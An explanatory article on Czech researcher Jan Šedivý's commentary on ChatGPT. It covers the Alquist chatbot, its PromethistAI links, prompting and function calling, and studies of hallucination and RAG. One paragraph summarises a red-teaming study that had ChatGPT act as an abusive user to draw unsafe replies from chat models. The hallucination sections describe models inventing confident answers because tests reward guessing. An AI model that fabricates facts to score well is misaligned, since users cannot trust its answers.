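# Jan Šedivý's Czech media commentary on ChatGPT and large language models

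## Before ChatGPT: Šedivý's work on conversational programs

Jan Šedivý is a Czech researcher in speech and language technology. He heads the big data and cloud computing group at the Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC) at the Czech Technical University in Prague. He also led the students who built Alquist, a program that chats with people through Amazon's smart speakers. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Czech podcasts and television asked him to explain it. Since then he has talked in public about how such programs work, why they invent facts and what they will change. How much weight his views deserve depends partly on his earlier work and his commercial interests at the time he was speaking.

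Šedivý spent much of his career getting computers to understand speech. He took his doctorate at the Czech Technical University in 1983 and taught digital signal processing before moving to IBM, according to the notes to a Voicebot podcast episode, *Professor Jan Sedivy on Winning the Alexa Prize SocialBot Challenge* (2021). The team biography on Amazon Science's *Alquist (2021)* page credits him with 19 US patents. It lists him as a researcher and research manager at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center from 1992 to 2008 and a technical lead manager at Google from 2008 to 2010, after which he returned to the university.

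Speech recognition is also one of the places where language models first proved useful. A language model estimates how probable a word, a sentence or a whole text is in a given context. That is the definition in Libovický (2024), in *Více než jen ChatGPT*, a lecture at Charles University in Prague. The usual method goes word by word, and multiplies the probability of each word given all the words before it:

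P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In a speech recogniser, an acoustic model identifies the speech sounds a recording might contain, and a language model then ranks the possible texts by how likely they are. If the sound fits both "two tickets" and "too tickets", the language model ranks "two tickets" higher. Recognisers have relied on language models since the 1990s, as Libovický notes. Šedivý joined IBM in the same decade.

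The same calculation can write text as well as rank it. The program works out which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A large language model (LLM) does this with a neural network trained on a very large body of text. At its release, ChatGPT was a free chat page running on such a model, GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further for dialogue. A user typed a question or a request (the prompt), and the program composed a reply piece by piece, without looking anything up. The magazine CzechCrunch told its readers that ChatGPT could draft a contract or an email, write computer code and suggest a Christmas present. "Even in Czech," the magazine added, in the translation available as GoodAI's *CzechCrunch Interview with Marek Rosa* (2023).

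### How Alquist worked in 2019

Older chatbots mostly used lines that people had written in advance. In a rule-based dialogue, rules determine which line comes next. *Conversational AI*, a set of lecture slides (Šedivý, 2023), shows the simplest kind, in which the bot asks a question, the user presses a button, and the program moves one step down a tree. Such a program is safe and rather dull because it can use only the lines written for it.

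*Alquist* (Pichl, Matulík and colleagues, 2018), the team's paper on its first entry in Amazon's contest, already described the program as a hybrid of rules and machine learning. Šedivý explained what each was used for in a 2019 blog post about a presentation that drew almost eighty people to CIIRC.

The bot then had 30 topics, including sport, politics and travel. For each topic, a dialogue designer wrote Alquist's messages and guessed what the user would reply. The designer prepared these exchanges as templates, sentence patterns the program could fill in, and joined them into a tree in a graphical editor. Software then generated a large set of sentences from the tree. The team used those sentences to train an LSTM (long short-term memory), a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items. The network learned to predict the next sentence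 on the topic. In live conversation, each topic had its own network, which worked together with several rules. Other components identified keywords and names and detected profanity.

The network was used because people rarely phrase an answer the way a designer expects. A network trained on many variants can still find a sensible continuation. Šedivý wrote that the hybrid design made the conversation "much more robust", though he gave no figures. He also mentioned that Alquist composed some replies with generative algorithms, but didn't say how many.

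Alquist and ChatGPT both predict what comes next. But Alquist's network predicted whole sentences within a single topic, using examples based on what one designer had imagined, while an LLM predicts fragments of words and learns from text on nearly everything. By the time Šedivý commented on ChatGPT, he knew the principle well and understood better than most commentators how much manual work it had taken to keep a smaller system talking.

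### The 2021 version and the Alexa Prize

According to *Alquist 4.0* (Konrád, Pichl and colleagues, 2021), hand-designed dialogues give their designers complete control but cover only the most common things people say. When a user says anything else, the bot falls back on a prepared line that usually makes no sense. The new version therefore had to detect when an input was "out of domain", meaning not covered by the script, and then have a neural network write a new reply based on the conversation so far.

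*Flowstorm* (Pichl, Marek and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the platform on which the team built the 2021 Alquist. The program first masks names, so that "My favorite movie is Matrix" becomes "My favorite movie is {movie}". It then converts the sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle between that vector and those of the designer's sample replies. If even the closest sample scores below a threshold that the developers found by trial, the program treats the input as out of domain. Otherwise, a small classifier picks the branch. For an out-of-domain input, the generator typically writes a statement and a question, waits for the user's answer, adds one more statement and returns the conversation to the script.

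Jakub Konrád, the team leader, gave an example in Amazon's *Advancing the field of conversational AI with the Alexa Prize*. A customer said that the children had not liked a film and asked why. The generator replied that this was strange, because it had thought the film was a kids' movie. Konrád also recalled a few conversations in which Alquist and the customer chatted about their respective partners. Nobody had programmed Alquist to do this, and the team was pleasantly surprised. But Alquist had made up its partner, which was an early example of the problem with invented facts.

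Most of the system still chose among texts that people had written. One network picked which piece of trivia suited the conversation. Konrád and colleagues reported that, in a test on fifty annotated exchanges, the best version chose the right item out of five 65% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. In *ALQUIST Insight*, a later set of slides, Šedivý (2025) wrote that 2021 was the first time the team had been "relying on LLMs", but this needs some qualification. The generator in Flowstorm derived from GPT-2, a 2019 model at least a hundred times smaller than GPT-3, and was typically used to keep the conversation going when the script ran out. Generated text contributed a lot to the win, as Konrád also reported, but the win depended on the scripts as well.

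The contest was Amazon's Alexa Prize. University teams built social bots, programs meant to hold an open and entertaining conversation, and Amazon's customers rated them. Alquist's record follows.

| Year | Contest | Alquist's place |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First Alexa Prize | Second |
| 2018 | Second Alexa Prize | Second |
| 2020 | Socialbot Grand Challenge 3 | Third |
| 2021 | Socialbot Grand Challenge 4 | First |
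| 2023 | Socialbot Grand Challenge 5 | Third |

CIIRC CTU reported the early results when it announced the 2021 victory and its prize of half a million dollars. Amazon Science also confirmed the win when it published the 2023 results. Šedivý accurately summarises the record as five entries, all finishing in the top three.

Alquist won with an average rating of 3.28 and an average conversation of 14 minutes and 14 seconds, according to Amazon. It still missed the company's goal, which was a score of at least 4.0 out of 5 from the judges, with at least two-thirds of conversations staying coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. No team reached the goal in 2023 either.

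The victory is the most likely reason Czech journalists called Šedivý. His Prague team had beaten Stanford at building a chatbot about fifteen months before chatbots became front-page news, and he could explain the subject in Czech. His first interview after ChatGPT's release, an episode of the podcast Update, covered both ChatGPT and Alquist. Others commented too. CzechCrunch turned to Marek Rosa of the AI firm GoodAI, and Libovický (2023) offered his own explanations in *Questions and answers about ChatGPT and large language models* because he felt that "not everything is being said quite right" in the media. Šedivý's institute also helped, as its tenth anniversary coincided with his Czech Television interview in 2023.

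### PromethistAI, Elysai and Alquist Insight

Šedivý's interest in selling this technology predates ChatGPT. In October 2020, AI Science Café (2020) announced that he would discuss plans to turn Alquist into a product. The Prague firm PromethistAI seems to have existed by then. It keeps Flowstorm's open-source code in its repository, and the Flowstorm paper lists Šedivý under both CIIRC and PromethistAI. Four of his co-authors are also affiliated with both the university and the firm.

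That by-line is the firmest evidence of the tie, since he is one of the paper's authors. CIIRC CTU also lists "Alquist, Promethist" as his group's projects. His rank in the company is less well documented. The Org, an online directory of company staff, describes him as co-founder since November 2019 in one profile, *Jan Sedivy*, and as co-founder and chief R&D officer in another, *Jan Šedivý*. Both profiles are second-hand, and neither gives a shareholding. The firm and the university have remained linked. Czech Technical University's *Jan Pichl presents ChatGPT and the Future of Conversational Technologies* (2023) announced a lecture by an Alquist veteran who was by then PromethistAI's chief technology officer, and in April 2026 Czech Technical University (2026) still listed the firm as a partner in an AI centre that the university coordinates.

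This matters for the slides of November 2023, whose title page gives only the university as his affiliation. The demonstration that answers questions about a 400-page caravan manual is at a PromethistAI address, and a self-repair assistant for T-Mobile customers is at a Flowstorm one. Another slide presents Elysai, a phone app in which users talk to animated characters about their feelings. Šedivý claimed on that slide, without citing a study, that users confide more readily in such a character, which he called a "Digital Persona", than in another person. The App Store page for *Elysai* lists PromethistAI as the developer and seller of the free app and describes it as a showcase for the firm's platform. His documented connection to Elysai is therefore through the company, and what he personally contributed to the app is unclear. He may well have told the audience about these connections.

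At the end of the same slides, Šedivý wrote, "I find it disturbing that certain individuals are only highlighting the challenges and risks," and said he was optimistic that AI would improve people's lives. Two years later he was presenting Alquist Insight, his group's software for office work, with instructions to get an NVIDIA DGX Spark (a small AI computer), add Alquist Insight and enjoy the productivity. Those slides list Porsche, BMW, Škoda, Lego and Prague's city hall among the industrial partners.

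None of this counts against his explanations of how a network predicts text, which anyone can check and which earn him nothing. But when he forecasts productivity or advises companies to adopt AI, he speaks as a supplier. He knows from experience what customers struggle with, but he also has a supplier's reasons for optimism, so these claims need outside evidence.

### Appearances from 2023 to 2026

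Most of what Šedivý said to Czech audiences exists only as audio or video in Czech. The written record consists of two sets of slides, one quoted sentence, a podcast headline and a few short notices, most of them from his own institute, which had reason to present him well. The slides are his own words but omit whatever he added while speaking. A notice may show that he discussed a subject without showing what he claimed, and a programme description may mix the presenter's opinions with the guest's.

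- Early 2023: the podcast Update, with Lukáš Pilka, on ChatGPT and Alquist. A recording, with a brief summary in CIIRC CTU's *How the ChatGPT works*.
- Around 1 June 2023: an interview on the news channel ČT24 about conversational AI. A recording, with a brief summary in CIIRC CTU's *Future of the Conversational AI*.
- November 2023: the lecture slides *Conversational AI*, on the blog of the Czech internet company Seznam.cz. Text, in his own words.
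- Undated: a talk at the Seznam.cz forum on AI and efficiency. A recording, with a summary and one direct quotation in CIIRC CTU's *Jan Šedivý*.
- February 2025: a ČT24 studio comment on the AI summit in Paris. A recording, with a one-line notice in CIIRC CTU's *Jan Šedivý on AI Summit in Paris*.
- Autumn 2025: the podcast Host Reportéra, with Tomáš Poláček. A recording, with a programme description in CIIRC CTU's *Reportér podcast*.
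- November 2025: the slides *ALQUIST Insight*. Text, in his own words.
- Around the turn of 2025 and 2026: a ČT24 report on the building of large data centres. A recording, with a notice in the news list of CIIRC CTU.

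## 2023: how he explained ChatGPT and language models

CIIRC CTU's notices about Šedivý's two 2023 interviews summarise the questions but none of his answers. Lukáš Pilka of the podcast Update asked him how developers could use ChatGPT to build chatbots and how his students were developing Alquist. The notice for the ČT24 interview lists the institute's work on conversational AI, the future of the field and its practical uses as topics. Neither notice mentions GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Šedivý also left it out of his November slides, so there is no written evidence of his opinion of it.

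Those slides are the fullest text he produced that year. He probably showed them at the LLM Meetup at Seznam's Prague headquarters on 2 November, the event named on another speaker's slides, *Velké jazykové modely v prostředí firmy* (Cmejrek, 2023).

### From training to conversation

Šedivý began with pre-training, in which a model learns grammar, facts, "reasoning abilities" and some common sense from vast amounts of text. He didn't write how it learns them, but Libovický had explained that in February. The model receives human writing in batches of tens of thousands of words. After each batch, it adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the text it has just seen slightly more probable. It learns facts in the same way, without being taught them separately. For example, a model that has learned to predict "Prague" after "the capital of the Czech Republic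 is" can answer a question about the capital.

The second step is fine-tuning on a narrower set of texts that includes dialogues. A model that has only been pre-trained continues a text in any plausible way, so it may follow a question with another question. Training on dialogues makes an answer more likely.

Šedivý did not include human feedback on his slide, though he may have discussed it aloud. It accounted for much of the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In Libovický's account, annotators first wrote sample dialogues and then marked the model's answers as good or bad. OpenAI trained additional networks to imitate those marks so that training could continue without people. Experts estimated that the whole process required between hundreds of thousands and millions of annotations.

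He also wrote that chatbots "consider the entire conversation history", which is true only of fairly short conversations. The software around the model puts the earlier messages in front of the new one and submits everything as a single text. That text has a maximum length, called the context, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. It could take less Czech because, as Libovický pointed out, the model splits Czech words into smaller pieces, often of two or three letters. Once a conversation exceeds this limit, the software has to drop or shorten something.

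His last two entries are processing the user's input, in which the chatbot extracts information and works out the intent, and generating a reply. This division fits Alquist better than ChatGPT, because Alquist had a separate classifier for intent, whereas an LLM processes the question in the same calculation that predicts the next token.

### The GPT-3 figures

Šedivý illustrated GPT-3's scale with its 175 billion parameters, 96 attention layers, 800 GB and context of 2,048. An attention layer is a stage of the calculation that weights earlier words by how much they matter for the next one. The design comes from Google's 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which Šedivý put on the same slide as the Beatles' "All You Need Is Love".

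Three of the figures match OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It is unclear from the slide what the 800 GB measures. If he meant the training text, OpenAI filtered 45 TB of compressed web pages down to 570 GB. Those pages supplied about four-fifths of the tokens in the collection, so the whole collection would come to around 700 GB. If he meant the space needed to store the model, 175 billion parameters at four bytes each also take up 700 GB. (Libovický did the same calculation but mistakenly got 561 GiB instead of about 652 GiB.) Šedivý's number is somewhat high on either reading, but it is the right order of magnitude.

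GPT-3 was more than three years old by then, and ChatGPT had never run on the original version. But OpenAI had published few details about GPT-3.5, so anyone who wanted firm numbers had to cite those for GPT-3.

On another slide, about cost, Šedivý asked how to divide a computing budget between more parameters and more data, and how much Czech text was publicly available. He also wrote that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper in the end. The developer pays for training once but for running the model with every reply, and a model with fewer parameters needs less computing per reply. GPT-3, by contrast, had 175 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

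### The age puzzle

Šedivý called prompting an "art" of giving the model clear and relevant text. One technique is to put examples in the prompt. The GPT-3 researchers typically used 10 to 100 solved examples followed by one unsolved case, and the model picked up the pattern without any change to its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which each example also includes the reasoning steps between the question and the answer.

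Šedivý noted that writing those examples by hand is expensive. He cited a method that automates the work. A program sorts questions into clusters, picks a typical one from each and has the model write out the reasoning. In the simplest variant, the user gives no examples and just adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

He illustrated the idea with a puzzle. A man is fifty, and his daughter is thirty years younger. Her sister is two years older than she is and twenty-five years younger than the man's wife. How old is the wife? The answer on the slide, evidently a chatbot's, calls the man's age x. With w for the wife's age, it runs:

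- The daughter is x − 30.
- Her sister is (x − 30) + 2 = x − 28.
- The sister is also 25 years younger than the wife, so x − 28 = w − 25.
- Therefore w = x − 28 + 25 = x − 3, and 50 − 3 = 47.

The answer is right, because the daughters are 20 and 22, and 22 + 25 = 47. The algebra is unnecessary, since the puzzle gives the man's age in its first sentence.

Writing out the steps helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. If the user asks for only a number, the model has to get from the wording of the puzzle to 47 without any intermediate text. With the steps written out, the text already contains "x − 3" and only a small subtraction remains. A mistake in an early step can carry over into later ones in the same way, and a single solved puzzle can't show how often that happens. Šedivý put "reasoning" in quotation marks on a separate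 slide that introduces chain-of-thought prompting, but not on the slide about pre-training. Developers have since trained models to write such steps without being asked, so requesting them is less useful now than it was in 2023.

### How a model calls a function

When ChatGPT was released, all its knowledge was in its parameters, and there was no straightforward way to update it. One remedy on Šedivý's slides is to give the model passages from trusted documents. Another is function calling, in which a developer supplies a list of functions (small programs) that the model can call. Šedivý illustrated this with a weather example from OpenAI, which he credited.

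1. A user asks what the weather is like in Boston.
2. The model, which OpenAI has fine-tuned to recognise such cases, writes a request in JSON, a format with labelled fields that other software can read. The request names the function get_current_weather, with Boston as the location and Celsius or Fahrenheit as the unit.
3. The developer's software reads the request, fetches the weather and adds the result to the prompt.
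4. The model turns the result into a sentence.

The slide covers the first two steps. The other two show that the model only writes a request, which ordinary software then carries out. Šedivý's second example, also from OpenAI, turns a question about how many orders a company placed last month into a database query. He added that because a credit card company records every transaction, a customer could ask when he last made a particular one. Such answers can be current and exact, but only if the model picks the right function and fills in the right details. A badly written query returns a wrong number that looks as precise as a correct one.

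Alquist did something similar in 2023 with several small models. One decided whether a reply needed outside facts, and another wrote the search query. Kobza, Čuhel and colleagues, including Šedivý, reported in *Alquist 5.0* (2023) that their best version of the first model made the right decision in 85% of test cases, compared with 63% for BlenderBot 3, the chatbot whose design they had started from.

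### Why Alquist still used scripts

Šedivý's team kept using hand-written dialogue even after ChatGPT made it look old-fashioned. When Alquist reached the final in the summer of 2023, Šedivý told Technický týdeník, a Czech technical newspaper, that Alquist used "hybrid" technology combining language models with scripts. In the November slides, he said that Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters, generated 30% of the text.

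The team's paper gives 7 billion, which is probably correct. *Tartan*, a rival team's paper, reports that the team tried the 13-billion version, but it needed more memory than the graphics processor on their Amazon machine had. The Alquist paper has no figure corresponding to the 30%. Kobza and colleagues reported that their version of Vicuna wrote 92% of the replies from Barista and a second, smaller model wrote the rest, but Barista was only the part of Alquist that generated text.

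The journal version, *Alquist 5.0* (2024), gives the reasons for the hybrid. The best bots in the previous contest had relied mainly on prepared dialogues, and no bot built almost entirely on an LLM had won an award. Chatbots that used only a language model still had quality problems. The team assumed carefully written dialogues would do better on common subjects such as films, food and music, and linguists from PromethistAI helped with these dialogues. But scripts had gaps, and returning users would soon hear the same lines again.

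So the designers let the model take over at four kinds of moment:

- The user says something the script doesn't cover.
- The user asks a question back. If Alquist asks for a favourite ice cream and hears "Vanilla. What's yours?", a script recognises "vanilla" and ignores the rest.
- A designer has written only an opening question or a fun fact, and the model continues from there.
- The script would otherwise offer an empty "I see" or "Got it".

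In all four cases the model kept control for only a limited number of turns, because the team had found that the chance of a nonsensical reply rose with each consecutive generated reply. The program also took control back early if the user sounded bored, for instance by saying "I don't know". Speed was another difficulty on a voice device, as Barista needed 2.2 seconds on average to reply with Vicuna and 1.3 without it.

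The team also tried fine-tuning on dialogues, the second step in Šedivý's account of training, with modest results. Students chatted with several versions of Barista without knowing which was which and rated each reply from 0 to 5. All versions beat BlenderBot 3, but full fine-tuning of Vicuna on the team's dialogues brought no statistically significant gain over the original. A lighter method, which changes far fewer parameters, seemed to help, though not under the strictest test. Vicuna had already been trained on conversations, which may be why further training added little. The size of the experiment is uncertain because the first paper reports six students and just over 800 rated replies in total, while the journal version reports more than 800 from each participant for each system.

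A team in the final from the Stevens Institute of Technology disagreed with the hybrid approach. The team described in *NAM* a bot with no hand-written rules in its main architecture, and argued that this was simpler and potentially better. GauchoChat from Santa Barbara won, as UCSB announced in *GauchoChat team wins overall first-place for the Alexa Prize SocialBot Grand Challenge*. Alquist's third place shows that a hybrid was still competitive in 2023, but not which design was better, because customers rated whole systems, including their speed and what appeared on the screen.

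Šedivý recommended the same mixture for chatbots in general. In his slides, he suggested using rules to detect keywords, remind the user of the topic and steer the conversation back when it wanders. He wrote of "striking the right balance between steering and flexibility". This was sensible advice for a firm whose chatbot has to get a customer through a form.

### Rosa and Libovický on the same model

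Marek Rosa, the founder of GoodAI, made much stronger claims about ChatGPT than Šedivý did. In the January 2023 interview that GoodAI translated, he called it "just a step before general AI", meaning AI that can learn many kinds of task flexibly. He thought that it understood what it read. He argued that a program can predict the end of a mystery novel much better by considering the characters' motives and how the world works than from the words alone, and that large models seemed to do this. He also credited ChatGPT with "some awareness". But he didn't consider it full general AI, because it couldn't work completely on its own or learn from its mistakes.

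Libovický described the dispute over whether language models understand language without clearly taking a side. The American linguist Emily Bender argues that meaning comes from a speaker's intention, so a language model, which has no intentions, can only parrot its training data. Many researchers reject at least part of this argument. Some dispute her definition of meaning, and others reply that ChatGPT does more than imitate, because its training also rewarded answers that annotators liked.

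Šedivý didn't take up this argument in his slides. He used "understand" loosely and treated the model as a powerful component that needed other software around it. Of the three, Libovický best explained how the training worked, Rosa made the boldest claims about what it had produced, and Šedivý was the most useful to someone who wanted to build a chatbot.

### The complaint about risk

On his last slide before the thanks, Šedivý called it "disturbing" that some people stressed only the challenges and risks of AI. He didn't name them. Warnings that year included a March open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, and a May statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park ended on 2 November, the day of the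 meetup.

He had a case, because the gravest warnings concerned future systems, and in 2023 there was little direct evidence about those. Existing systems were already useful, and teachers and companies that heard only about dangers did not learn how to use them. Libovický, who took the risks seriously, thought that attempts to restrict language models would fail and that schools should prepare pupils for them instead. Rosa compared refusing to use them to farming without a tractor. Tomáš Mikolov, Šedivý's colleague at CIIRC and a pioneer of neural language models, seems to have agreed. A podcast host whom CIIRC CTU quoted, probably in early 2024, summed up his position as "AI is not a threat".

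But the word "only" applied to few prominent critics. Several people who signed the May statement ran AI companies and were well aware of the benefits. Other risks were already visible. Libovický listed fake news, automated fraud, political propaganda, and the racial and gender bias that models learn from their training text. He expected considerable social damage if nobody acted. Rosa, though enthusiastic, asked what purpose people would serve once a cheaper machine could work autonomously and make its own tools.

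Šedivý also co-wrote a study with Kobza and others on his team, in which they had ChatGPT play a badly behaved user for 1,000 turns against several older chat models and used classifiers to flag unsafe replies. The classifiers flagged a considerable proportion, and larger models weren't necessarily safer. People who checked the flagged replies judged about a third of them harmless. The team wrote of an "urgent need for more effective safety measures". They added a filter that combined classifiers with a list of forbidden words and phrases, partly because Amazon's safety rules for the contest were strict.

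## 2023 and 2024: invented facts and answers drawn from documents

Near the end of his November 2023 slides, Šedivý listed problems in conversations with chatbots. The first was hallucinations, false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. The rest of the list seems to reflect years of running a social bot. Replies are often too terse. The bot repeats itself in other words, keeps the conversation shallow, brings up irrelevant things, contradicts itself, misunderstands the user and changes the subject too quickly. It can also be irritating or take too long to answer.

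Users notice most of these faults immediately, but an invented fact can be as fluent as a true one, and they may have no way to tell the two apart. Alquist's made-up partner did no harm in a chat about relationships, but a made-up instruction for a gas heater could cause harm. The slides describe two ways of basing a chatbot's answers on text that people have written. They don't explain what causes hallucinations.

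### Why a model invents a birthday

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

Their explanation begins with pre-training. A model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns it can learn at that stage. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. But it has learned that a date follows "was born on", so it writes a date.

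Kalai and colleagues turned this into mathematics by comparing writing with an easier task, which is to judge whether a given statement is valid when half the statements are true and half are random errors. They proved that, approximately,

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging

The full version subtracts two corrections. The first is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, and the second is small when the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as they tend to be after pre-training. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the training text, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The proof assumes that every sentence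 in the training text is true, but real training text contains mistakes, which the model can also repeat.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in 365 chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

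They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure then scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average by answering, so it should decline. This part of the paper is less certain than the proof, because it shows that the tests reward guessing but not how much of the hallucination in finished models comes from that.

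The same paper points out that a program could avoid hallucination altogether by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else, an approach close to Šedivý's simplest method.

### Prepared answers matched by meaning

A writer prepares an answer, then several versions of the question that should lead to it. When a user asks something, the program finds the version closest in meaning and returns the prepared answer without using a model to generate text.

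Šedivý's example is a question in Czech about how to register an industrial design (the protected appearance of a product) abroad. The alternative questions use different verbs, and one leaves out the word for "design". All of them lead to the same safe but not very helpful short text, which sends the user to the relevant section of the office's website.

He recommended the method for tens to hundreds of questions, preferably short ones. It's fast, needs little computing power and no training, and is easy to update. He noted that its main weakness is difficulty recognising questions outside its subject. The program can always find a closest match among the prepared questions, even if none is similar to what the user asked. It can't invent a rule about industrial designs, but it can give a correct answer to a different question. Alquist's similarity threshold was meant to catch such cases.

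### RAG and the caravan manual

Preparing answers by hand is impractical for a long document. For the 400-page caravan manual, Šedivý showed retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which works as follows:

1. Software splits the manual into short passages.
2. A neural network converts each passage into a vector, as Alquist did with users' sentences, and the software stores the vectors in a database.
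3. When a user asks how to connect the water pipe, the network converts the question in the same way.
4. The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
5. A language model receives those passages together with the question and writes an answer.

His slide speaks only of the "closest representation". The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. For a question q and a passage p,

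cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

where ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the vectors. A score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. Real vectors usually have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an illustration. Suppose the question about the water pipe is (0.8, 0.6), a passage about the water connection is (0.6, 0.8) and a passage about air conditioning is (0.96, −0.28). All three have length 1, so the scores are:

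- Water connection: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- Air conditioning: 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × (−0.28) = 0.60

The software passes the model the text about the water connection. If the manual had no such text, the air conditioning passage would have the highest score, 0.60, and the model would receive it unless the developer had set a higher minimum score. Even a score of 0.96 shows only that the passage is about the right subject, and the passage may still lack the answer.

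Šedivý also recommended RAG for facts that change over time. When the manufacturer revises the manual, the operator replaces the document and does not have to retrain the model.

### "Only answers what it actually knows"

Šedivý made a much stronger claim for RAG in a talk at the Seznam.cz forum. CIIRC CTU quotes him in Czech and translates his words as "The RAG algorithm only answers what it actually knows". He called this great because many systems don't do it.

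The institute's post has no date but is probably from autumn 2024, about a year after the slides. It directly follows CIIRC's *Martin Mikšík v České Televizi*, about an interview at the 2024 engineering fair in Brno. It seems to come before CIIRC's *Mikolov, Urban and Goertzel in panel session "AI Horizonty"*, which is next to the fifth 2024 issue of the university's magazine.

Taken literally, the sentence is wrong, because the model in a RAG system still has everything it learned in pre-training, and nothing in the five steps above forces it to keep to the passages or to decline to answer when they don't help. But the institute chose this one sentence from a talk, and Šedivý may have meant a system whose developers have added a rule to answer from the retrieved text or decline. Companies sold such systems. The legal software firm Casetext promised in 2023 that its assistant would answer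 from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested promises of this kind. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick ones that made the products look bad. They put the questions to three research tools that use RAG and to GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

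The RAG tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and had the highest hallucination rate. Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on far fewer documents, came closest to the behaviour Šedivý praised. It declined to answer, or failed to cite support for its answer, on 62% of the questions. It still hallucinated on more than one question in six, and its direct answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

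Some errors began with the search. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the vectors matched because the text kept mentioning a judge and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. In other cases, a tool found the right document but got its content wrong. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. Law is a hard test because rules differ between courts and later decisions overturn earlier ones, so questions about a caravan manual should produce fewer errors. But a manual can cover several models with different fittings, and a passage about the wrong model would look just as relevant.

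### When the passage doesn't contain the answer

Joren, Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A model labelled pairs of questions and texts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases.

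With retrieved text, the models answered more questions correctly but declined to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is the intended effect of RAG, since the retrieved text made some questions answerable. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text made them more confident.

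A system that answered only when its documents contained enough information would be more predictable, but it would also withhold many correct answers. The models were right in 35% to 62% of cases where the text was insufficient, sometimes by luck on a yes-or-no question and often because they had learned the missing fact in pre-training. A milder filter, which combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

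### Measurements from 2026

More recent models are much better at declining unanswerable questions with retrieval than without it. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test published in October, measures how often a model correctly declines such questions and, separately, how well it does on answerable ones. The table gives its results for three models, in per cent.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, no retrieval | With one search | With repeated searches | Accuracy on answerable questions, no retrieval | With one search |
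|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 23.8 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 54.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 37.7 | 73.9 |

This is the best evidence for Šedivý's claim. Without search, Gemini 3 Flash tried to answer nearly every question. After a single search, it declined most of the questions it should have declined, but still answered more than a quarter of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more cautious, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions, compared with 95.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Repeated searching made all three models decline less often, perhaps because it turns up more text that looks relevant. None of the three is among the strongest models now available, which may do better.

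How often a commercial RAG system declines to answer depends heavily on its maker, not just on its use of RAG. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of the questions, OpenAI's system 3.3% and Google's 0.2%. When they answered, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time.

Models also invent more answers when the documents are longer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database, so that he knew every fact in them, and asked 35 open-weight models about people and things that the documents never mentioned. Any specific answer was therefore an invention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other leading models 5% to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested exceeded 10%. This is a point in favour of RAG, because retrieval gives the model only part of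 a long document. At 400 tokens a page, the whole caravan manual would come to 160,000 tokens.

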